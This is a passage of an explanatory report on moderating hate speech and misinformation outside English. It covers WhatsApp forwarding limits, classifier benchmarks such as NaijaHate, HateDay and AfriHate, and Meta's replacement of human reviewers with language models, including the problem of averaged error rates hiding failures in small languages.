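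Real delays could be shorter, because one forward to a group of 94 people, the average size of the Tamil Nadu groups before the experiment, reaches all of them at once, and a campaigner can save a video and send it again as new. The limits may still affect false messages more than others, because research cited in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) found that text messages containing misinformation were shared more often, by more users and in more public groups. The limits also slow popular true messages, such as a warning that a polling station has moved.

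Fact-checkers can also work with messages that users choose to show them. Many run tiplines, numbers that people can message to have a suspicious claim assessed. During Brazil's 2022 election, fact-checking organisations worked together on tiplines and supplied a feature in the electoral court's WhatsApp chatbot (Hale, Belisario and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election*).

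A tipline reaches only people who already have doubts, but regular fact-checks may help others. In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues encouraged people in South Africa to read or listen to fact-checks sent over WhatsApp for six months. Participants absorbed much of the content and became better at telling true claims from false ones. People who abstained for weeks in the other experiments showed no such improvement on average, perhaps because avoiding a rumour doesn't teach anyone why it is wrong.

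Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, found that people in public groups in Brazil and India went on sharing misinformation widely after fact-checkers had debunked it. They proposed that WhatsApp flag such content without breaking its encryption. For instance, a phone could check a picture against a stored list of known fakes and warn the user of a match, without sending the result to the company.

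A government that already orders platforms to block its critics could demand that WhatsApp add the critics' videos to that list, and users would then see warnings on accurate reporting. Fact-checkers would also have to find and assess each fake first, which takes longer in languages with few fact-checkers. A limit on forwarding is cruder, but it works as well in other languages as it does in English.

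## How well automated detection works outside English

A hate speech classifier, unlike a limit on forwarding, depends on the words in a post, so it can work well in one language and badly in another. Outsiders can't run Meta's classifiers, so researchers have tested publicly available models instead. Even in English, these models do far worse on ordinary posts than on the datasets researchers usually test them on. Newer models have narrowed the gap between languages but haven't closed it.

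### How software learns to recognise hate speech

A hate speech classifier usually starts as a general language model trained on a huge amount of unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune it, adjusting it until its scores for labelled posts match the labels. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) took a multilingual model, trained it further on 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets and fine-tuned it on about 4,000 labelled ones. Hateful tweets are too rare to collect by random sampling, so the annotators began with tweets that contained slurs or the names of frequently attacked groups. Over 25 more rounds, they labelled tweets that an early version of the classifier had scored as likely to be hateful. This added many insults that weren't on the original keyword list.

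Most languages have too few labelled posts for this, so developers rely on transfer from English and other well-resourced languages. A multilingual model represents sentences with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, whatever their language. If developers fine-tune it on English posts that compare an ethnic group to cockroaches, it may also flag the same comparison in Swahili, even though nobody labelled a Swahili example. The safety filter described in *CREST* (2025) is meant for 100 languages, but its developers trained it on translated examples in only 13.

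Transfer works less well if the model has seen little text in a language. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text. Russian alone makes up 13%. Transfer also fails when an insult has no English counterpart. English examples would not teach a model that *madoadoa*, the Swahili word for stains in the Kenyan detergent video, can refer to people of an unwanted ethnic group.

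An LLM can moderate posts without labelled examples, because the platform puts its written rule into the prompt along with the post. The platform can change the rule by editing a sentence, whereas changing what a classifier detects may require people to relabel thousands of posts. Adding a few labelled posts to the prompt often improves the LLM's answers. But the LLM still has to interpret the post, so a shortage of training text in the language affects it too.

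### Why a good classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags

Recall is the share of hateful posts that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the classifier flags. As an invented example, suppose that 5,000 of one million posts (0.5%) are hateful.

| | Stronger classifier | Weaker classifier |
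|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Hateful posts flagged | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Hateful posts missed | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Permitted posts flagged | 9,950 | 29,850 |
| Precision | 29% | 8% |

Even with the stronger classifier, 71% of flagged posts are permitted ones, because permitted posts outnumber hateful ones 199 to 1. If a platform used the stronger classifier in English and the weaker one in Amharic, Amharic speakers would face 2.5 times as many missed violations and three times as many wrongful flags as English speakers.

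A platform could make the same results look much better by reporting accuracy. The stronger classifier is right about 98.9% of all posts, but a program that flagged nothing would be right about 99.5%. That program would also have no false positives, so *BabelSafe* (2026), a comparison of multilingual safety filters, highlights the false-positive rate only for filters with a recall of at least 50%.

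How accurate a classifier appears depends as much on the test posts as on the measure. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the stronger classifier would have a precision of 99% on a collection in which half the posts were hateful. Many research collections contain a large share of hateful posts because researchers built them by searching for slurs.

Researchers often report F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Another common score, average precision, measures how well a classifier ranks posts. It is 100% if every hateful post ranks above every permitted one. If the order is random, it roughly equals the share of posts that are hateful.

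### Tests on ordinary tweets

For a realistic test, *NaijaHate* also includes 30,000 Nigerian tweets chosen at random. The four annotators came from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, and three of them labelled each tweet. Only 49 tweets, or 0.16%, were hateful.

The best classifiers reached an average precision of 83–90% on the collections rich in hate speech, but only about 34% on the random sample, which is still about 200 times better than chance. On the random sample, Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments, scored 4%, and GPT-3.5, an early LLM from OpenAI, scored 3%. A classifier fine-tuned on American posts flagged a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you?" because it contains a word spelled like an English slur.

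Tonneau and colleagues calculated that human reviewers could find 60% of the hateful tweets by reading the highest-scoring 1% of tweets, about 9,200 a day. Roughly one in ten of those would be hateful. Reviewers would have to read ten times as many to find 76%. A small team could read 9,200 tweets a day but probably not ten times that number.

Many of the same researchers then extended the test to more languages in *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They sampled randomly from all tweets posted on September 21, 2022, taking 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three annotators labelled every tweet in their language or country. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

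The best available model for each language averaged 23% across the five European languages and 9% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. English scored only 10%, about the same as Arabic and well below French (38%) and Spanish (34%). The scores by country were 43% for India, 31% for Nigeria, 12% for the United States and 9% for Kenya.

Part of this variation comes from how common hate speech was in each sample rather than how well the models understand each language. Hate speech made up 1.7% of the Indian tweets but 0.2% of the Kenyan ones. A classifier that caught 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have a precision of 58% in India and 14% in Kenya. The Kenyan score is also very uncertain because the sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

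The amount of labelled data didn't explain the differences either. Scores were higher where existing datasets covered the kinds of hate that people posted. In India, for example, 41% of the hate was religious, mostly against Muslims, and existing Indian datasets covered religious hate well. English datasets contained too little political hate. However, *HateDay* counts attacks on people for their politics as hate speech and Meta doesn't, so some of the missed tweets would not have broken Meta's rules.

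Many false alarms came from crude language, because ordinary insults share much of their vocabulary with hate speech and are far more common. Models also flagged people quoting hateful remarks, a mistake that may also have led to the removal of some Burmese news outlets' reports.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest because the LLMs tested in *HateDay* were small models from 2024, and platforms have private models and user data that may improve detection. But hateful posts are still rare, so even a newer model needs a very low false-positive rate to avoid flagging more harmless posts than hateful ones.

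### What 15 African languages needed

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) assembled tweets in 15 African languages. Native speakers familiar with the local culture labelled the tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral. Each language had three to 11 annotators, led by another native speaker who checked quality.

The table compares two models' F1 scores for the hateful tweets in ten of the languages. One model was fine-tuned on the tweets from all 15 languages, and the other, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received 20 examples in its prompt.

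| Language | Fine-tuned model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 88% | 80% |
| Tigrinya | 85% | 64% |
| Oromo | 80% | 73% |
| Zulu | 80% | 68% |
| Amharic | 78% | 68% |
| Xhosa | 72% | 38% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 69% | 61% |
| Algerian Arabic | 56% | 71% |
| Somali | 33% | 45% |
| Yoruba | 12% | 53% |

The fine-tuned model did better in seven of the ten languages, sometimes by a wide margin, and GPT-4o did better in the other three. In Yoruba, where the researchers had few hateful tweets to train on, GPT-4o's general knowledge partly made up for the shortage.

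The result for Tigrinya, a language in which Meta reported no proactive detection in 2021, is the most revealing for the war in Ethiopia. The researchers got useful results by training on about 3,500 Tigrinya tweets along with the tweets in the other languages. A company with Meta's resources could have labelled that many posts in weeks. However, the score of 85% would be lower on ordinary posts, because 58% of the Tigrinya tweets in the collection were hateful.

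People also found these judgements hard. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators scored 0.81 in Zulu and Kinyarwanda but only 0.46 in Tigrinya and Somali. A word's meaning can also vary within a country. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

### How far newer models have narrowed the gap

General tests show clear progress in African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* compares models on seven tasks, including reading comprehension and mathematics, in English and 14 African languages. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 81% in English and 44% in the African languages. Gemma 3, its successor of the same size, scored 80% and 53%, which narrowed the gap from 37 to 27 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a gap of 14 points.

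GPT-4.1 was almost as good in African languages as in English at identifying a text's topic (85% against 90%). It was much worse at deciding whether one statement follows from another (68% against 89%). Moderators need the second skill to recognize veiled threats, because people who make them seldom state what they want others to do. The best models of late 2026 are much better than GPT-4.1, so the gap is probably smaller now.

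*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply written policies, which is closer to what platforms now want LLMs to do. Doctors, teachers, lawyers and other specialists in six African countries wrote questions, which the researchers used to generate policies and conversations between a user and an AI assistant with LLMs. They translated these into ten African languages and tested whether 15 models could tell if the assistant had broken the policy. This table gives F1 scores for five of the models.

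| Model | Policy and conversation in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98% | 83% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99% | 88% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50% | 45% | 38% |

The numbers in brackets are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. OpenAI designed both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy a user supplies. The larger version did worse, so a company can't assume that a bigger model will handle small languages better. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety filter, has built-in categories of harm, which put it at a disadvantage in a test of new policies.

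Eleven of the 15 models did better when the policy stayed in English and only the conversation was in an African language. Platforms could easily use their English policies in the same way, especially Meta, which already treats the English version of its rules as primary. Translation quality may explain part of the difference, because the machine translations of the policies were often worse than those of the conversations.

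When both texts were in the African language, the models shown in the study's breakdown misjudged 24% of the Swahili cases but 44% of those in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. The researchers dropped another Malawian language, Tumbuka, because its translations were too poor to use. A test that depends on machine translation thus leaves out the languages that computers handle worst, so the remaining scores understate the gap.

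Specialised safety filters have lagged behind general LLMs. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested both on safe and unsafe chatbot requests in ten African languages, each labelled by three native speakers. Nearly half of the filters had an F1 score of 53% or less, little better than random guessing on a set split about equally between safe and unsafe requests. The researchers' own filters, trained on the new data, performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. Small models are cheaper to run, so labels from native speakers could make careful screening affordable in languages that earn platforms little money.

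*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested hate-speech detection models on short statements in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, some hateful and some harmless but similarly worded. Native speakers checked the statements, leaving 13,579 reliable cases. The models had most difficulty with slang, and also struggled with implied hatred and with statements that repeat a hateful remark to condemn it. These tests can expose particular faults, but they don't show how a model would perform on a platform.

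### What tests of chatbots add

AI safety institutes and other public bodies from nine jurisdictions, including Kenya and Singapore, have tested whether chatbots resist harmful requests in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were usually slightly less safe outside English. The results for every language were within about 10–15% of the English result.

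The institutes also had another LLM judge whether each answer was acceptable under written criteria, a task much closer to moderating other people's posts than a chatbot's refusal is. The LLM and human annotators disagreed about 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but only about 5% or less in Swahili, Malay, Cantonese and English.

These results don't match the amount of text available in each language, since Japanese has far more than Swahili. The LLM judge often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. A reviewer of social media posts faces a similar problem when a user writes "I'm not calling for violence, but" and then names a target. The institutes ran most tests once and had few annotators per language, so small differences are weak evidence. They concluded that LLM judges still need human oversight.

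In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial chatbot models and found 22 that were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. This shows that poor safety outside English isn't inevitable, but many of the configurations were the same model with a different randomness setting, so this is weaker evidence than 22 separate models would provide.

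A model can also look safe because it failed to understand a request. *AfriGuard* found that models often gave no help with harmful requests because their answers made little sense, not because they refused. In moderation, a model that can't understand a threat may leave it up.

### What users and researchers report in four languages

Benchmarks can't measure how people adapt to unreliable moderation. Over 18 months, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes. CDT's *Content Moderation in the Global South* compares the four cases.

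Maghrebi Arabic is a group of North African dialects with an estimated 100 million speakers, according to the Internet Society Foundation (2025), which funded the research. But it is low-resource, because most available Arabic text is in other varieties. In *New CDT research report*, Thakur blames inaccurate moderation on poor training data for the dialects and a lack of diversity in the teams that build the software.

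Maghrebi users often disguise words to get past the filters because they suspect political censorship. This may protect a critic of the government, but people who post threats can use the same disguises. A classifier trained to recognise these spellings will find both kinds of post and must still tell them apart.

Users also organise mass reports because ordinary reports don't work, which is understandable given how few reported posts Facebook removed in Myanmar. But if a platform responds to the number of complaints, a well-organised group can use mass reports to silence a lawful opponent.

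For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. The researchers attribute the tools' weaknesses to colonial biases and systemic problems as well as a shortage of data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that more data in each language won't necessarily help people who mix languages or scripts, because the resources for each don't cover mixed posts.

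*AfriHate*, a paper by African researchers, recommends involving local communities in collecting posts, labelling them and making moderation decisions. It also says that models built on its data should not be used to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers should check their output. Such checking would be slow for a platform with millions of posts a day.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

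A classifier can also harm speakers of the language it covers, as Meta's record during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021 shows. The Oversight Board asked for an independent examination of whether Facebook had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, including through automation. Meta commissioned BSR, the consultancy that had assessed Facebook's role in Myanmar. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen published the results in September 2022 in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*.

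Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, according to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*. Arabic speakers were therefore more exposed to wrongful removals, while hostile posts in Hebrew were more likely to stay up until somebody reported them. A Hebrew classifier would catch more of those posts, but it would not help Arabic speakers whose lawful posts Meta had removed.

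One of the best-known errors came from a manually added block list entry, not a classifier. A worker at one of Meta's contractors blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa because the name of a banned armed group, the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, contains the same word. Al-Aqsa is also a mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest, and the block hid the hashtag from search results when many people were using it to follow events there. Checking a sample of posts with the hashtag would have revealed the mistake.

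BSR found no intentional bias in the data it reviewed, but found several cases of unintentional bias that affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Meta's policies on terrorist organisations contributed, because Arabic posts were more likely to be linked to a banned group. Better software could reduce mistaken links, but it would still remove lawful political speech if the policy was too broad.

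BSR also praised some of Meta's response. According to Meta's *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine*, the company quickly opened an operations centre staffed by regional experts and native speakers of both languages. Lawfare reports that Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, said it was assessing six, and rejected one. The rejected recommendation was to fund public research on how platforms' policies should relate to their legal duties on terrorism.

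## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models

In January 2025, Meta loosened its hate speech rules and stopped searching for most of the less severe violations. Large language models did not get a leading role in its moderation until March 2026, when the company announced that they would take over much of the work of its human reviewers. Facebook's worldwide removals of hateful posts had already fallen by 80% before that announcement, so the new models are very unlikely to have caused the drop. They may have caused some of the mistakes that Meta's employees have described since, especially outside English.

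### Looser rules and fewer searches

Fortune (2025) reported that the new rules let users call gay people mentally ill but still banned Holocaust denial and blackface. Meta also deleted the warning that hate speech "in some cases may promote offline violence" from its explanation of the policy. Facebook had acknowledged a similar link between hate speech and violence after the attacks on the Rohingya.

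In July 2026, an Australian royal commission on antisemitism questioned Meta about the changes. According to GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes*, Meta's internal talking points listed "immigrants are criminals" as permitted, although the company still restricts attacks on race, religion and ethnicity. These two rules are hard to apply together where people describe an ethnic minority as immigrants. Myanmar's authorities have long called the Rohingya illegal immigrants from Bangladesh, so a reviewer has to decide whether "immigrants" in a Burmese post means migrants in general or the Rohingya.

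For the Rohingya, the change in detection probably mattered more than the change in the rules. Mark Zuckerberg said at the time that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but would also take down fewer innocent people's posts (Information Age). According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company did this by switching off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, raising the thresholds of others, and sometimes requiring several layers of review before a removal.

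Meta presented these steps as a way to reduce mistakes in the United States, where it says it halved them by the end of March 2025. If it used the same test elsewhere, it would have switched off software most often in the languages where the software was weakest, leaving speakers of those languages to depend on user reports.

### Fact-checking and Community Notes

In the United States, Meta also ended its programme of fact-checking by outside organisations. In early 2025 it began testing a replacement there called Community Notes, in which users write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes.

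Fact-checkers kept a role elsewhere, including in the EU, where Meta still bans advertisements containing material they have rated false, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025. However, Meta intends to take Community Notes abroad. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that the Oversight Board had agreed to advise on a worldwide expansion, and its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes the board's opinion as guidance for the international rollout.

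Notes could work badly in some of the countries where false rumours are most dangerous. A note generally appears only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. This is a sensible guard against partisan notes when there are many contributors. But in Ethiopia in 2021, a note correcting a rumour about Tigrayans would have needed agreement between people on opposite sides of a war, while communications were down in parts of the north. Professional fact-checkers couldn't investigate the claims about Raya Kobo either, but Meta can pay fact-checkers to work in a small language, and it can't count on enough volunteers to do so. According to the digital rights group SMEX, the Oversight Board has told Meta to keep assessing how well Notes work, particularly when false claims threaten public safety.

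### Why removals fell by 80%

Human Rights Myanmar compared Meta's figures for the second half of 2024 with those for the second half of 2025. They cover Facebook worldwide.

| | Second half of 2024 | Second half of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals for hateful conduct | 12.2 million | 2.5 million | −80% |
| Share found before a user report | 95% | 66–74% | |
| Removals for violence and incitement | 11.5 million | 1.4 million | −88% |
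| Share found before a user report | 98% | 71–81% | |

The Australian commission heard data that agree with the first row, Information Age reports. Facebook removed about 5.8 million hateful items in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. Instagram's removals fell from 7.4 million to 2 million over the same period. The 12.2 million can't include Instagram, which removed 8 million items in the third quarter of 2024 alone, according to Voronoi. GCN reports a 79% fall across Meta's platforms, but that figure fits Facebook alone. The fall for Facebook and Instagram together was 76%.

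About half of Facebook's drop came within three months of the January announcement. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports 3.4 million removals for hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018.

Almost all of the fall in removals was in posts that Meta's own systems found. The percentages in the table imply that Facebook removed around 600,000 hateful posts after user reports in late 2024 and between 650,000 and 850,000 a year later. Removals after proactive detection fell from 11.6 million to less than 2 million, and the increase in removals after user reports offset very little of that drop.

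They may have had little reason to try. Facebook rejected most of Human Rights Myanmar's reports. Malcolm Byrne, a member of the Irish parliament, said Facebook had refused to remove any of the hate speech against LGBTQ+ people that he reported in the year after the change, according to GCN. The new rules may have allowed some of those posts.

Removals very probably fell partly because Facebook was leaving up many more violations, as Zuckerberg had said it would. For fewer mistakes to account for the entire fall in hateful conduct removals, about eight in ten of the 2024 removals would have had to be wrong. Meta estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, leaving aside large spam attacks. Looser rules account for some of the difference, because posts that Meta now allows no longer count as violations. But removals for violence and incitement fell even further,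 and the best-known rule changes did not concern threats.

### Meta's evidence that little got worse

Meta's main answer is that prevalence, its estimate of how often people see content that breaks the rules, stayed roughly the same for most kinds of violation, though bullying and violent and graphic content rose slightly on Facebook in early 2025. Prevalence can stay stable while removals fall steeply if most of the posts Facebook used to remove had few viewers. A small audience would be less reassuring for a post giving a professor's home address than for an ordinary insult, because the address is dangerous even if only a few people read it.

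A worldwide figure also barely reflects changes in small languages. Benjamin Good, Meta's director of content policy, told the Australian commission that hateful conduct makes up about 0.02% of content, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta*. If a language accounted for 0.5% of that content and its share of hateful conduct rose tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2%, the worldwide figure would rise only to 0.021%, which would still round to 0.02%.

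Meta's other measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% and 92% by the middle of 2026. This is a modest improvement on December 2024, when one or two removals in ten were mistakes, and it matters to people whose lawful posts stayed up.

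A company can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff check samples of removed content, so the measure doesn't count violations the company missed. Meta also combines samples from several languages into one estimate, so an average of 91% could include a language in which half the removals were wrong.

### From a trial to half of all reviews

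Meta first used LLMs in a limited way. In May 2025, it said they were removing posts from reviewers' queues when they classified them with high confidence as breaking no rule. This saves reviewers' time, but a model that misclassifies a Burmese slur with high confidence would keep the post from reviewers who could recognise it. In December, Meta said it would move to more advanced models "over the next few years".

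Meta (2026) repeated that timetable in March in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta’s Apps With AI*. The announcement said that the new systems:

- stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught;
- reduced user reports about accounts impersonating the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%;
- caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes;
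- cut views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

These results are useful, but none concerns hate speech, incitement or false voting information. A stolen logo can reveal a fake shop in any language, but recognising a threat may require knowing a local nickname. The announcement also gives no results by language to support Meta's claim to cover the languages of 98% of people online.

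By June the change was happening faster than expected from the timetable. LLMs had taken over about 50% of the review requests that previously went to people, and Meta planned for them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises a Financial Times report. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) overstates the 90% goal by applying it to moderation in general. The 50% is a share of the reviews people used to do, not of all moderation decisions, most of which software was already making.

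Informants at Meta said the company wanted the savings, which could reach billions of dollars, to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied this and said the models were better. The models could be better even if Meta also wanted the savings, but a company that needs the savings has a reason to cut staff before it has finished testing.

Meta had also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, according to heise online. A test of one model in Amharic isn't evidence of how well another performs in the language, even if the other is larger.

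### Staff cuts and errors outside English

Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would cut back on firms such as Accenture, which supply human reviewers. APC recounts that in May Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, about a tenth of its workforce, including people on its integrity teams. Neither figure shows how many speakers of any given language Meta lost.

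On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. (Harrison Dupré reverses the second figure, writing that some teams had two-thirds of their staff left.) Employees complained that the AI systems struggled with nuance outside English and removed legitimate posts. One said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case.

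The employees know the systems from the inside, and their account fits the benchmark results for African languages. But they gave no error rates, and people whose colleagues have just lost their jobs may notice the replacement's failures more than its successes. A count by Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, is also consistent with their account. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate of recorded takedowns therefore rose about sixfold, but the actual rate may have risen less, because the group may have recorded more takedowns as it became better known.

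Meta's language tools can make embarrassing errors even in Portuguese, for which the company has plenty of data and reviewers. In a filing during the Brazilian dispute, President Lula's campaign cited comments calling Flávio Bolsonaro a "futuro presidiário", or future prisoner. Meta's automatic translation rendered this as "future president", according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. A moderator who relied on that translation would have mistaken an insult for praise, although the translation tool is not itself a moderation system.

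### How 13% fewer mistakes can include 50% more

Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers "on average" and found 10% more violations. It had given the Financial Times the same figures in June. If these figures hold in every language, they are a strong argument for the change, because the systems would both make fewer mistakes and miss fewer violations.

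An average doesn't show whether they do. The table gives an invented example in which people wrongly decide 10% of cases in every language, while LLMs make 20% fewer mistakes than people in the larger languages and 50% more in the smaller ones.

| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by LLMs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger languages | 900,000 | 90,000 | 72,000 | −20% |
| Smaller languages | 100,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | +50% |
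| All languages | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 87,000 | −13% |

Meta could truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes even if one user in ten got much worse service. The 10% gain in violations found could also hide a loss in smaller languages. If 90% of the violations that human reviewers caught were in larger languages, and LLMs found 15% more in those languages but 35% fewer in the smaller ones, the total would still rise by 10%.

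The worldwide average can hide a sharp rise in mistakes in a small language. If Tigrinya accounted for one decision in a thousand, mistakes in Tigrinya could increase tenfold and raise the worldwide total by less than 1%.

None of this shows that moderation got worse in small languages. Meta says it compares the models with its most experienced reviewers and uses the models only where they consistently do better than its current methods. The loss in the table could happen if Meta applies that condition to worldwide averages, but not if it applies it to each language separately. Meta could show whether moderation got worse by publishing the results it already has for each language.

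### The case for using the models

Human reviewers have a poor record in many of these languages. If Facebook closes some Burmese reports because a timer has run out, a model that reviewed every report would be an improvement, even if it was often wrong. Seven fluent reviewers left up the call to besiege Brazil's Congress, and TikTok blamed a person for overruling software that had correctly flagged hateful South African advertisements.

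Software can also add review capacity faster than a company can hire people. During anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, according to a consultancy cited by APC. Rioters destroyed 232 homes, and three people reportedly died. Recruiting and training 50 Sinhala speakers would have taken weeks. Meta says its new systems can increase capacity in any language as needed. That would be valuable in the hours after an assassination or a disputed election result, if the model understands the language well enough.

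The models may also help users complain. Meta's AI support assistant usually answers within five seconds and can take reports, explain a removal and follow an appeal. Meta is introducing it in every language that Facebook and Instagram support. An assistant that takes reports in Burmese would address the Rohingya plaintiffs' complaint about an English-only form.

Using language models can also spare reviewers from traumatic material. The technology writer Charles Arthur, whom Heer quotes, points out that critics object when companies expose people to the worst material on the internet, and object again when software does the work and traumatises nobody. Nobody should have to watch beheadings all day if software can recognise them reliably. Local knowledge also matters least in judging nudity and gore, though a model may still mistake a journalist's picture of an air strike for forbidden violence.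 Meta credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026.

The Oversight Board's co-chairs also saw promise in the plan. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that it could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and improve moderation in low-resource languages. They warned that models still struggle with sarcasm and coded language, and asked Meta to publish test results from different cultures and conflict zones.

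### What happened at X and TikTok

X cut its moderation staff before Meta did, dismantling much of its trust and safety operation after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. According to APC, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, then found that the use of derogatory terms for gay men had risen by 58% and for transgender people by 62%. X sued the group, and a court dismissed the case in March 2024. X also restored banned accounts and loosened its approach to speech, so the staff cuts may not have caused the whole increase. Counting slurs also works best in languages where researchers already have good lists of them.

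TikTok's EU moderation team has shrunk by 41% and Meta's by 23%. Neither company has to publish such figures for Kenya or Bangladesh.

### Testing in each language and country

A useful test can be small. If people get 10% of decisions wrong in a language and the model gets 15% wrong, comparing about 700 decisions by each has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Confirming a 13% improvement would take nearly 7,900 decisions by each. Meta could therefore check for serious harm in 100 languages with 70,000 decisions by the model and as many by people, far fewer than the millions of items it was removing each day in 2024.

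Fluent readers should judge the posts blind, and Meta should report wrongful removals and missed violations separately. It should also give separate results for countries that share a language, as Bangladesh and India share Bengali.

Meta also plans to use AI tools to help measure prevalence, which could make the figures cheaper to produce and more detailed by language. But if the models that measure and remove hate speech both fail to recognize a slur, Meta's figures will make the problem look rare, and only people who know the slur will be able to identify the error.

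### Keeping local reviewers and human appeals

Meta trains the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions, according to heise online. As the models take over more cases, people will make fewer new decisions for the models to learn from, and the shortage will be worst in languages that already have few reviewers.

Local reviewers would be most useful if Meta gave them random samples of what the model had removed and left up, as well as the hard cases it passed to them. They could then correct mistakes the model made with high confidence and add new terms. Good told the Australian commission that Meta had found many people using "Zionist" as a code word for Jews to get past its rules. Meta's policy staff know English well enough to notice this, but the company has to employ people who can notice code words in Tigrinya or Sinhala.

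Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account, but it makes no such promise for individual posts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that even people who lose accounts often find that they can appeal only through more AI. A second model can correct a random error by the first, but if both misclassify the same Somali idiom, the appeal will fail for the same reason the post was removed.

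Meta doesn't have enough people to review every appeal, so it should reserve human review for appeals in the languages where its tests find the most errors. People who report threats need the same right to appeal as people whose posts Meta removes. Otherwise Meta will hear mainly about wrongful removals and will tune its models to leave more posts up.

### Changing systems around elections

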